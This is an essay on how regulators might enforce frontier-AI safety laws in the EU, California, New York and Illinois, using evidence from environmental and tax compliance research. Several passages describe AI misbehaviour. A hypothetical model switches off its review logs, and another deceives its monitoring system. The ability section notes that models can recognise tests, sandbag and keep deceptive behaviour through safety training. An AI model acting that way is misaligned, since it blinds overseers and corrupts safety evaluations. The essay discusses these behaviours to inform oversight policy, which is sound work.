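# Enforcing rules on frontier AI developers: what the evidence on business compliance suggests

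## What frontier developers must do and what counts as compliance

Officials enforce a law by checking whether companies comply and responding when they do not. Since August 2025, a growing set of laws in the European Union and the United States has placed safety duties on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a regulator finds that a developer has broken one of these laws, it must decide what to do first, and what to do next if the company does not fix the problem. It could call the company and ask about it, send a formal warning, seek a fine, or try to halt the use of the model. Environmental, tax and workplace safety regulators have faced the same choice for decades, and researchers have measured the results.

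A regulator is a public body that checks on firms or acts against violations. In the EU, the regulator for frontier AI is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. In California, developers send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue them. New York similarly divides the work between a new office in its Department of Financial Services and its Attorney General. A sanction is any unwelcome consequence that a regulator or court imposes for a violation, such as a fine, a public finding of fault or an order to stop. A licence is a permission that a firm must have before doing an activity, and that the authority can refuse or take back. Banks and nuclear power stations need licences to operate.

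Compliance can mean either paper compliance or real compliance. In paper compliance, a company's documents and procedures satisfy the wording of a rule while the risky conduct continues. Real compliance is conduct that achieves the rule's purpose. Suppose a developer uses its newest model in-house to write and run software, and its engineers notice that the model sometimes switches off the logs that let them review its work. The law requires the company to send a regular summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. The company sends one on time that deals carefully with biological weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out the logs. This is paper compliance. Real compliance would mean finding out why the model disables its logs and stopping it. If another company found and fixed the same fault but sent its summary two weeks late, it would break the rule's wording but serve its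 purpose. A regulator that checks only whether documents arrive on time would penalize the second company but not the first.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts "providers" of general-purpose models into two tiers. The duties for both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Every provider falls under the lower tier. The European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as of 27 July 2026) sets out four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for respecting copyright, and it must publish a summary of the content it used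 for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and that could spread widely, for example to public health or security. As the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model itself. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision on a public reference site, lists what the providers of such models owe in addition:

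- evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These phrases are broad, but a code of practice can spell out what they require. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves this purpose, and signing it is voluntary. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, but following a code does not. A provider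 that follows neither still has the same duties and must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

### Duties in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

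A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety plan called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the measures the company takes at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally. The plan addresses catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer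 or user.

The company must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it or, if someone is in imminent danger, to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

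The governor signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and publication duties. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless the company has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the office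 does not judge whether the model is safe before the company may proceed.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

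### Disclosure, own plans and outside standards

The duties in these laws fall into three kinds, and each asks something different of the official who has to prove a violation.

| Kind of duty | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing | Technical documentation on request; public summary of training content; serious-incident reports | Safety framework; transparency reports; internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Largely as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement |
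| Following one's own published safety plan | No separate duty in these two articles | Comply with the published framework | Comply with the published framework |
| Meeting an outside standard | State-of-the-art evaluation; mitigation of systemic risk; adequate cybersecurity | No required level of model safety | No required level of model safety |

Disclosure duties are the easiest to police, at least on the surface, because an official can check whether a document arrived on time and covers the required items. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the document is true. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They also let developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the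 redactions and keep the full version for five years. The company in the earlier example may well have misled the state by leaving out the logs, but someone would have to know about the logs to prove it.

Requiring a developer to follow its own plan makes its voluntary promises legally binding. Officials can enforce this duty without knowing the best way to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because they only have to compare what the company did with what it promised to do. But the company writes the plan, and its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. The New York State Senate's text partly addresses this by requiring the plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Both states also let a company change its plan if it publishes the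 new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Under that wording, a developer could loosen a commitment, act under the looser version, and tell the public some weeks later.

The EU goes furthest in holding developers to outside standards. Under Article 55, a provider that follows its own plan exactly can still be in violation if the plan was not good enough. But the AI Office has to show that an evaluation fell short of the state of the art, or that a safeguard did too little, and the company probably knows more about the model than anyone else. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, the dispute is narrower because officials can start with the measures in the Code.

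Lawmakers in the American states chose the lighter course deliberately. California State Assembly staff called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" in their analysis of the bill and contrasted it with SB 1047, the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. John Bailey defends the choice in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that lawmakers should begin by making developers disclose what they do, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reasonable argument about what to put into a statute, but it leaves a developer in California able to comply fully and still run a level of risk that an informed outsider would reject. Even perfect enforcement would therefore produce less safety there than under a law that set its own standard.

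### Why the evidence comes from other fields

Nobody can yet say from experience which response works best on a frontier developer. California's law is eleven months old. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, about six weeks before the Act could be enforced (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Data will also come slowly. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests.

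Older fields of regulation have evidence about enforcement that AI lacks. When inspectors visit some factories and not others, researchers can compare later injuries or emissions at the two groups. There are many comparable firms, and the outcome is something other than the firm's own paperwork. Tax authorities can send different letters to different groups of taxpayers and see who pays. Such studies give credible estimates of what a visit, a warning or a fine achieves. It is uncertain how far these estimates apply to AI, for four reasons.

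There are very few frontier developers. A study of thousands of workplaces can average out the differences between them, but one AI company's response to one fine may depend mostly on who was running it at the time. With so few developers, a regulator can also watch all of them continuously, which no tax office can do with its taxpayers, and each side will remember how the other behaved last time. This could make persuasion work better than it does elsewhere, but it could also make the regulator reluctant to fall out with a company whose cooperation it needs.

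SB 53 requires a company to review its safety plan at least once a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. A procedure that gives a firm months to answer a warning suits a chimney much better than a model, which the firm may have replaced by the time it answers.

Some of the harm may also be impossible to undo. Most of the evidence borrowed from other fields concerns frequent violations that each do limited harm, such as an underpaid tax bill or an unguarded machine. A regulator can be lenient with those and adjust if that fails. The American laws aim at single events with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, where a policy that is right on average may still be wrong if it fails once. This is a reason not to copy schemes that become severe only after repeated violations. It applies most strongly to duties that concern the risk itself, and much less to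 failures such as a missing web page, where waiting does little harm.

The standards for frontier developers are also unfinished, whereas a factory inspector usually has a number to measure against. The AI Act still provides for an interim period before harmonised standards exist. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider every year which models and companies the law should cover, and New York's office may add its own reporting requirements. When a rule is this unsettled, a company that breaks it may have misread it in good faith, and a company that wants to evade it can plausibly claim the same. Findings from tax and environmental reporting should therefore apply best to the disclosure duties, where the required act is clear and officials can at least check whether it took place. They are a weaker guide to the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk,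 where regulator and developer may disagree about what counts as compliance.

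## Why firms obey rules, and which of these reasons hold for AI developers

A regulator choosing between a warning and a fine needs some idea of why a company broke a rule and what would make it obey next time. Research on business compliance suggests four reasons why firms obey. A firm may calculate that it would lose more than it would gain by breaking the rule. Its managers may feel a duty to obey the law, or to prevent the harm that the law addresses. People on whom the firm depends, such as neighbours, customers and staff, may insist that it behave well. Finally, however willing a firm is to comply, it can do so reliably only if it knows about the rule and has the skill to meet it.

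In 1984 the scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three types of firm that break rules. The amoral calculator breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable. The political citizen is generally willing to obey but breaks rules it thinks unreasonable. The incompetent organisation tries to comply but fails because its managers are disorganised or have misunderstood the rule. An official who mistakes one type for another will probably choose the wrong response. A large fine gives a calculator a reason to change, but it does not teach an incompetent organisation how to test a model. Patient advice can teach it that, but would give a calculator more time to break the rule.

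### Calculation

*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) uses the standard economic theory of compliance, which comes from Gary Becker. In this theory, a profit-maximising firm will comply with an environmental rule only as long as the penalty it expects for a violation exceeds the cost of complying. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance that the firm will receive it.

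For a frontier developer, the largest cost of complying is probably delay. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $200 million in its first month, and a rival is about to release a similar one. If thorough safety testing takes another month, the company gives up those sales, and some customers may sign up with the rival and stay there. A transparency report, by contrast, costs little to write, and anyone can see whether the company has published it. A developer that weighed only financial costs and benefits would therefore publish its documents on time but cut short the testing they describe.

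For a long time, pollution control seemed to show that firms do more than weigh the cost of complying against the likely penalties. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington observed that American authorities checked most polluters infrequently and seldom imposed penalties even when they found violations. Yet the polluters were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". Economists named this the Harrington paradox and have offered several explanations for it.

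In Harrington's explanation, firms still comply because they calculate that it is in their interest. A regulator can group firms by their past record, and inspect and punish recent violators more strictly. A firm with a good record then risks more than the fine, because a violation would move it into the strict group. Other economists have suggested that firms report their own violations in return for lenient treatment, or that managers care about their self-image and what others think of them. Inspections are also a burden in themselves. In Norway, a firm pays for its own inspection, which can cost up to about €25,000, and its staff lose working time.

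Nyborg and Telle doubted that firms generally comply when enforcement is weak. They traced the citations for this claim and found that several later papers relied only on Harrington's article or his sources, and that two studies of lax enforcement in the United States and Britain had reported violation rates often far above 50 per cent. They then examined Norwegian records on 794 firms with pollution permits between 1992 and 2002. At first, the records seemed to show the paradox of high compliance despite weak enforcement. Firms that had to file annual reports were inspected only once every 27 months on average, the agency considered prosecution after about 3 per cent of inspections, and serious violations rarely lasted.

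But from 1997, when the agency began to record violations directly, inspectors found at least one in about 79 per cent of inspections. Of the firms they visited from 1997 to 2002, 93 per cent had at least one violation on record. Some violations were failures of paperwork or internal checks, which counted even if emissions stayed within the limit. Inspectors found major violations in 12 per cent of inspections, and most firms corrected them. Of the firms that officials recommended for closer scrutiny or possible prosecution after an inspection, 76 per cent received one of the two best ratings at the next visit.

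The agency's practice explains this pattern. It normally began with a warning letter and took no further action if the firm showed it had fixed the problem. A firm that ignored the warning faced fines, loss of its permit or prosecution, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Firms committed many violations that carried light penalties and few that carried heavy ones, as Becker's theory predicts. The journal version, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006), puts the conclusion more cautiously and calls the pattern "less paradoxical". The data come from one country, and the paradox may be real elsewhere.

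Measured compliance also depends on who measures it. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports an experiment with Norwegian firms that imported manufactured goods likely to contain hazardous substances. The environmental agency randomly assigned firms either to fill in an audit form themselves or to have an official fill in the same form on site. Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while self-audits revealed violations at 30 per cent. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been breaking the rules about equally often. Firms may have left out some violations because they didn't know the rules, not because they wanted to hide them, but their reports still made compliance look much better than it was.

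California and New York rely heavily on developers' own reports, so a year with few incident reports would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong. The Norwegian records also suggest that a regulator can forgive small failings and still control large ones, provided that firms believe they will be punished if they ignore a warning. But a calculating firm can wait for the warning before it complies, which is most dangerous where the harm cannot be undone.

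### Duty

Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, used data on Danish farmers to examine three motives for complying with environmental rules for agriculture. Calculated motivation comes from weighing the costs of compliance against the likely penalty. Normative motivation is a sense of duty to comply. Social motivation is a wish for approval from other people, who for a farmer might be neighbours or the inspector. Winter and May also looked at whether farmers knew the rules and were able to follow them.

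In a survey of farmers, normative and social motives influenced compliance as much as calculated ones, and awareness of the rules was critical. Formality from inspectors helped up to a point, but coercion could backfire. Survey data show which motives go together with compliance, but they cannot rule out that people who already comply come to describe themselves as dutiful. Farmers also usually run the businesses they own, whereas in a large company the person who feels a duty to comply may have no say over the release date. Even so, the study is a good reason to doubt any enforcement plan that relies on fear alone.

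The social psychologist Valerie Braithwaite studied the stances people take towards an authority that limits their freedom, which she calls motivational postures. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) lists five of them. *Commitment* means believing in the system and wanting to do right by it. *Capitulation* means accepting the authority and going along with it, without much enthusiasm. *Resistance* means doubting that the authority is fair and pushing back. *Disengagement* means no longer caring what the authority thinks. *Game playing* means looking for a way to obey the law's words while escaping its purpose.

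A posture is easier to change than a firm's type, and one person can hold several. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Braithwaite (2007) describes research she did with two colleagues on Australian taxpayers, including people the tax office had pursued for joining mass-marketed avoidance schemes. They found three main "selves" among the offenders: one that thinks morally, one that feels oppressed and one that tries to take control. On this view, officials should try to bring out the moral self and settle the oppressed self's grievances, so treating people fairly is part of getting them to comply.

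Resentment of one rule can also spread to others. Braithwaite reports that former students who were dissatisfied with their education and critical of Australia's student-loan scheme were less willing to repay through the tax system, and that this attitude was associated with more tax evasion generally. Belief in the tax system and in cooperation limited this. If AI companies react similarly, a regulator that imposes a badly designed filing requirement could lose goodwill that it needs for more important duties.

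The leaders of frontier developers express strong beliefs about the danger of their products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

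These statements are some evidence that leaders feel a duty to prevent a catastrophe, which is different from a duty to obey the law. Both duties favor compliance when a leader thinks a rule makes the technology safer. But a leader with sincere fears could break a safety rule for what seem to be safety reasons, if they think that a required test is useless or that the rule would give the lead to a less careful company. Kagan and Scholz's political citizen behaves this way, and such conduct may be more common among people who believe the stakes are enormous than among manufacturers of paper or cement.

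### Social licence

A firm that does not fear fines or feel much sense of duty may still behave well because it needs other people's acceptance. Researchers call this acceptance a social licence. Communities and customers can withdraw this informal licence by protesting, opposing a planning application or buying elsewhere.

The best-known evidence comes from mills that turn wood into pulp for paper. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, studied 14 of these mills in the US states of Washington and Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. All the mills used the same production technology, so differences between them would have other causes. The researchers chose some mills for their good or poor reputations and others for their location. They conducted about 70 interviews, mostly with managers, but also with regulators, environmental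 activists and others who knew the mills.

The mills did more than the law required. At the nine US and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permit limits, discharges of two standard water pollutants averaged 38 and 36 per cent of the permitted amounts. Part of this was a safety margin against accidental violations, but managers also described spending that no regulation required. One mill spent $13 million on an odour-control system because its neighbours complained. "The driver is to pacify the community," a manager said. The mill had been receiving 300 to 350 odour complaints a year. When the researchers visited, it had received about 50 that year.

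Gunningham and colleagues found that social pressure and law strengthened each other. After dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, were found in shellfish near British Columbia pulp mills in 1988, activists and worried consumers took up the issue. The provincial government tightened its rules the next year and in 1991 ordered the mills to eliminate chlorinated pollutants from their discharges by the end of 2002. The highest discharge of these pollutants from any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998. The law also gave the public new ways to put pressure on mills. In New Zealand, people gained the right to challenge changes to a mill's permit, and British Columbia published a score card of companies' environmental performance. One manager thought the score card kept mills in compliance because the public was more demanding than the agencies.

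*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003), a companion paper on the same mills, compared their emissions. Regulators in the United States had a reputation for stricter and more legalistic enforcement than those in the other countries, yet the American mills were as likely to be in the worse half of the sample as in the better half. Two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and agencies, differed widely in how much they polluted. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of commuters, and its environmental manager met local activist groups two or three times a month. The dirtier mill was the main employer in a small, isolated town. Its parent company was larger than the cleaner mill's and had a healthy profit margin, so lack of money does not explain its record.

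The researchers also sorted the mills by management style, from "Environmental Laggards" to "True Believers". Style predicted pollution better than the country or state did, with correlations of 0.76, 0.66 and 0.57 for the three pollutants they measured (1 would be a perfect match). However, the sample was small, and the researchers judged style partly by what managers had done about pollution, which may explain some of the correlation. They still credit tightening regulation and political pressure with large improvements over three decades, and social licence helps to explain the differences that remained.

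Social licence failed at some mills. One in New Zealand responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity, and in 1998 and 1999 it had the worst record in the sample for two of the three pollutants. According to Gunningham and colleagues, for such pressure to work, people must be able to detect the harm and trace it to a company, they must be organised enough to make demands, and someone with political or economic power must be willing to listen. Boycotts work best when the company has a brand to protect and when the harm is in the product itself. Dioxin became a powerful issue partly because it was present in nappies and coffee filters. The same researchers later studied road haulage, and their paper's title, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, suggests they thought such pressure could achieve little there alone (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham,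 2009).

Frontier developers have well-known brands, which should make them sensitive to scandal. But customers who would notice a chatbot's wrong answer have no way of noticing that the company skipped or poorly ran an evaluation of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Businesses that build on a model are in a stronger position than individual users because they can ask for test results before signing a contract, but even they would mainly care about failures that affect their own products.

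A developer's employees are the nearest equivalent to a mill's neighbours, because they can see what goes on inside. A company also depends on researchers who could take their skills to a rival. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

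These events show that staff are worried and willing to speak in public. It is harder to tell whether they have changed what any company does, and there is no evidence comparable to the falling discharges at the pulp mills. Those who signed the letter asked the government to act and did not threaten any employer. A resignation draws attention to a problem but also removes someone who might have noticed the next one. Staff pressure is probably most useful to a regulator when employees can report a specific fault and keep their jobs.

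Investors may well push against compliance. Gunningham and colleagues found that the demands of lenders, shareholders and customers, which they call the "economic licence", more often restrained costly environmental measures than encouraged them. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of money before the model earns anything, so investors have an interest in an early release. They also have an interest in avoiding a disaster that would destroy the company. But that interest is strongest for harms that they can foresee and that would fall on the company itself, whereas much of the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on people outside the company.

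### Ability

Lack of awareness of the rules, which mattered so much among Danish farmers, should be a minor problem for frontier developers because they are few and rich and employ lawyers to read statutes. Money is also less of an obstacle than it was for the pulp mills. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* found that companies with higher profits in the early 1990s generally had cleaner mills at the end of the decade. But AI developers sometimes don't know how to do what the law requires.

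A pulp mill can measure the pollutants in its waste water by a standard method, but an AI developer has the harder task of finding out what a model could do in the hands of a terrorist, or what it would do if no one were watching. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the tools for evaluating models have become more sophisticated while the task has become harder. Researchers have shown that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested, and that some can deliberately perform below their ability (known as sandbagging). If a model that could help with an attack gives poor answers during the test, the company may record in good faith that the danger is low. Experiments have also shown that deceptive behaviour can survive standard safety training, so a developer that finds a fault may not know how to remove it.

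Mehta also points out that discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In the example of the model that switches off its logs, the engineers who notice the fault may have no authority over the release, and the managers who do may never read the engineers' report. A competent company would decide in advance who must receive such a finding and what that person may stop. Any frontier developer could easily do this, and Norwegian inspectors spent much of their time checking requirements for internal routines of this kind.

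A regulator should separate these two failures, because only the technical one really limits what companies can do. Even that limit is a weak excuse, since a developer that cannot measure a risk can usually delay the model's release until it can, or release it to fewer people. If it releases the model widely anyway, it is responding to incentives, and the most important of these is often the conduct of its rivals.

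### The race between developers

A company may be willing to spend an extra month on testing only if its competitors do the same. The prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, shows how this can happen and what a sanction changes. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model, and each can either complete its safety tests or skip some. The numbers below are invented profits, in units of $100 million.

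| | B completes its tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A completes its tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A skips tests** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test their products before release. If both test, each earns 10. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and earns 12, while the other earns 2. If both skip them, neither gains a lead, faults in both products drive some customers away, and each earns 6. Each company earns more by skipping tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 6, although they would have preferred to both test and earn 10.

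Now suppose that a regulator penalises any company that skips tests, with an expected penalty of *F*. If B is careful, A compares 10 with 12 − *F*, and completes its tests when *F* is greater than 2. If B is careless, A compares 2 with 6 − *F*, and completes its tests only when *F* is greater than 4. An expected penalty below 2 therefore doesn't change either company's choice, and one above 4 makes both companies careful.

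When the expected penalty is between 2 and 4, each company does whatever it expects the other to do. At an expected penalty of 3, a company with a careful rival earns 10 by being careful and 9 by skipping tests. If the rival is careless, it earns 2 by being careful and 3 by skipping tests. The same law and penalty could therefore lead both companies to be careful or both to skip tests, and either outcome is stable. In this range, a regulator can improve compliance without raising the penalty by giving each company good evidence that the other is obeying.

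In the same model, if A faces an expected penalty of 5 and B is in a country that imposes none, A completes its tests and earns 2, while B skips them and earns 12. The rule gets A to test, but B wins the market. A then has a strong reason to lobby against the rule or look for a way around it.

Fear of a catastrophe does not necessarily stop companies from skipping tests. Suppose there is no penalty, a disaster would cost each company 3, and one careless company is enough to cause it. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful, because it earns 10 instead of 9. If B is careless, the disaster happens whatever A does, so A still does better by skipping tests, earning 3 instead of losing 1. That would be true even if the disaster cost 100. A leader can therefore sincerely believe the technology is dangerous and still build it if they expect others to build it anyway.

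This example is crude because it has two companies making one choice, whereas several AI developers release models repeatedly and can react to one another. The numbers are also arbitrary, and different ones would move the thresholds. But pulp producers behaved similarly. Gunningham and colleagues describe how the paper company Champion, expecting stricter rules, spent $330 million on environmental improvements at one mill in North Carolina. The mill's chlorinated emissions fell far below the level that the federal government eventually required. Pulp prices then dropped, Champion's competitors had lower capital costs, and Champion sold the mill in 1999. The researchers concluded that investors and lenders do not encourage very costly environmental measures unless regulation ensures that a firm's competitors will have to spend similar amounts.

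In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied whether or not its rivals paused too. Such promises are the hardest kind to keep in a race, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind rivals that carry on. A public statement in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the decision against the company.

The decision fits two explanations. The company may have wanted to be careful only if its rivals were too, in which case it would drop the promise and ask for rules that bind everyone. Or it may have dropped the promise because keeping it was expensive, and it might then ask for the same rules if it expected them to burden smaller competitors more. Amodei's later proposals for legislation are consistent with both. Better evidence would come from how the company behaves once a binding rule exists and its rivals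 are obeying it. If the first explanation is right, the company should then comply without much pressure. Either way, the episode shows that a regulator should not count on a voluntary promise that becomes expensive to keep.

### One company, several types

A large company can fit all three of Kagan and Scholz's types at once. For example, a developer's engineers might see a model deceive its monitoring system but not realise that the law counts this as a reportable incident. The company therefore reports it late, which is a failure of competence. The same company openly tells the AI Office that a test in the Code of Practice is uninformative and that it will use a different one. Here it acts as a political citizen, and it may be right. A month before a major release, its executives loosen the safety plan so that an unfinished evaluation no longer delays the release, and they publish the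 change within the 30 days that California allows. In doing so, the company acts as a calculator, and in Braithwaite's terms it is game playing, even if no one has broken the law.

*The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) describes a review of 33 studies of corporate crime that supports this caution about labels. The studies followed companies over time and found that offending was common, but a small number of companies accounted for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Some companies' records stayed much the same over the years, while others changed. A company's history therefore justifies closer attention to repeat offenders, but officials cannot tell from it why a particular violation happened.

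The company's behaviour around the violation is better evidence of why it broke the rule. A political citizen has reason to disagree openly, because it wants the rule to change. An incompetent organisation usually corrects the fault once someone explains it. A calculator hides what it has done, or complies only when the threat of punishment becomes serious. It can also pretend to be either of the others, especially where the standards are vague, but concealment is harder to explain away. If a developer's engineers reported that a model was disabling its logs, and a manager deleted that finding from the summary sent to the state, neither confusion about the rule nor honest disagreement with it would explain the deletion.

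## How large and how likely a fine must be to deter a frontier developer

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) is the source of the theory that a calculating company obeys a rule only if the expected penalty exceeds its gain from breaking it. A regulator that accepts this theory can work out the fine it needs by estimating what the company gains from the violation and how likely the company thinks punishment is.

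### The deterrence condition

Let *G* be the profit that a company gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that the regulator catches the company and makes it pay. (In the earlier example of two competing companies, *F* stood for the expected penalty, which here is *p* × *F*.) A company that breaks the rule gains *G* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average it comes out ahead by *G* − *p* × *F*. A company that cares only about average profit therefore complies when

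*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

To deter a violation, the fine must be at least *G*/*p*, where *G* is what the company gains from the violation and *p* is the probability of punishment it expects. If a violation earns $3 million and the company expects punishment one time in three, the fine must be at least $9 million.

The probability *p* is the chance that a regulator discovers a violation, proves it and successfully defends the fine in court. If the chances of success at each successive step are 50, 60 and 50 per cent, *p* is their product, only 15 per cent. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which covers fines for general-purpose AI models, also requires the European Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

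Becker pointed out that a state can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more. A 10 per cent chance of a $10 million fine has the same expected cost as a 50 per cent chance of a $2 million fine, but requires fewer investigators. This works less well on people who like taking risks, because they respond more to a rise in the chance of being fined than to an equal percentage rise in the fine. Once the fine reaches its legal maximum, the regulator can strengthen the threat only by making a fine more likely.

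Delay weakens a fine because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it earns a return of *r* a year and pays after *t* years, the condition becomes *p* × *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t* ≥ *G*. For a company that can earn 20 per cent a year, a $1 billion fine due in three years costs about $0.58 billion today. A fair procedure requires some delay. The Commission must tell a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a copy of the EU's procedural rules, also provides for access to the case file.

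The decision-makers may also lose much less than the company does, or fear something else more. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) imagined a manager who must pay a bribe to win a contract, and who thinks a criminal conviction would be three times as bad as losing their job. If paying the bribe carries a 25 per cent chance of conviction and refusing carries a 75 per cent chance of dismissal, the two expected losses are equal. A slightly higher chance of dismissal would make the crime the better choice for the manager, even if it were terrible for the company.

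Coffee thought most corporate crime happened at lower and middle levels, where managers had to meet their superiors' targets. At an AI developer, senior executives probably decide when to release a model, but a team that is late with an evaluation could face the same pressure. An executive who expects a bonus for an early release may leave before the company pays any fine. A founder who owns a large part of the company has more reason to care about its losses.

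### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has an annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of $50 billion, or about $4.2 billion a month. Skipping some safety tests lets it release a model a month early, which raises that month's revenue by 10 per cent, so *G* is about $0.42 billion. This counts all the extra revenue as profit, but the actual profit would be lower because running the model for more customers costs money.

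An early release could also be worth much more, because some customers may stay. If it brings in an extra 2 per cent of revenue for three years, *G* is $3 billion, even if the company does not grow.

| Gain from the early release | Fine needed if *p* = 0.1 | Fine needed if *p* = 0.5 | Fine needed if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more revenue for one month: $0.42 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.84 billion | $0.42 billion |
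| 2% more revenue for three years: $3 billion | $30 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |

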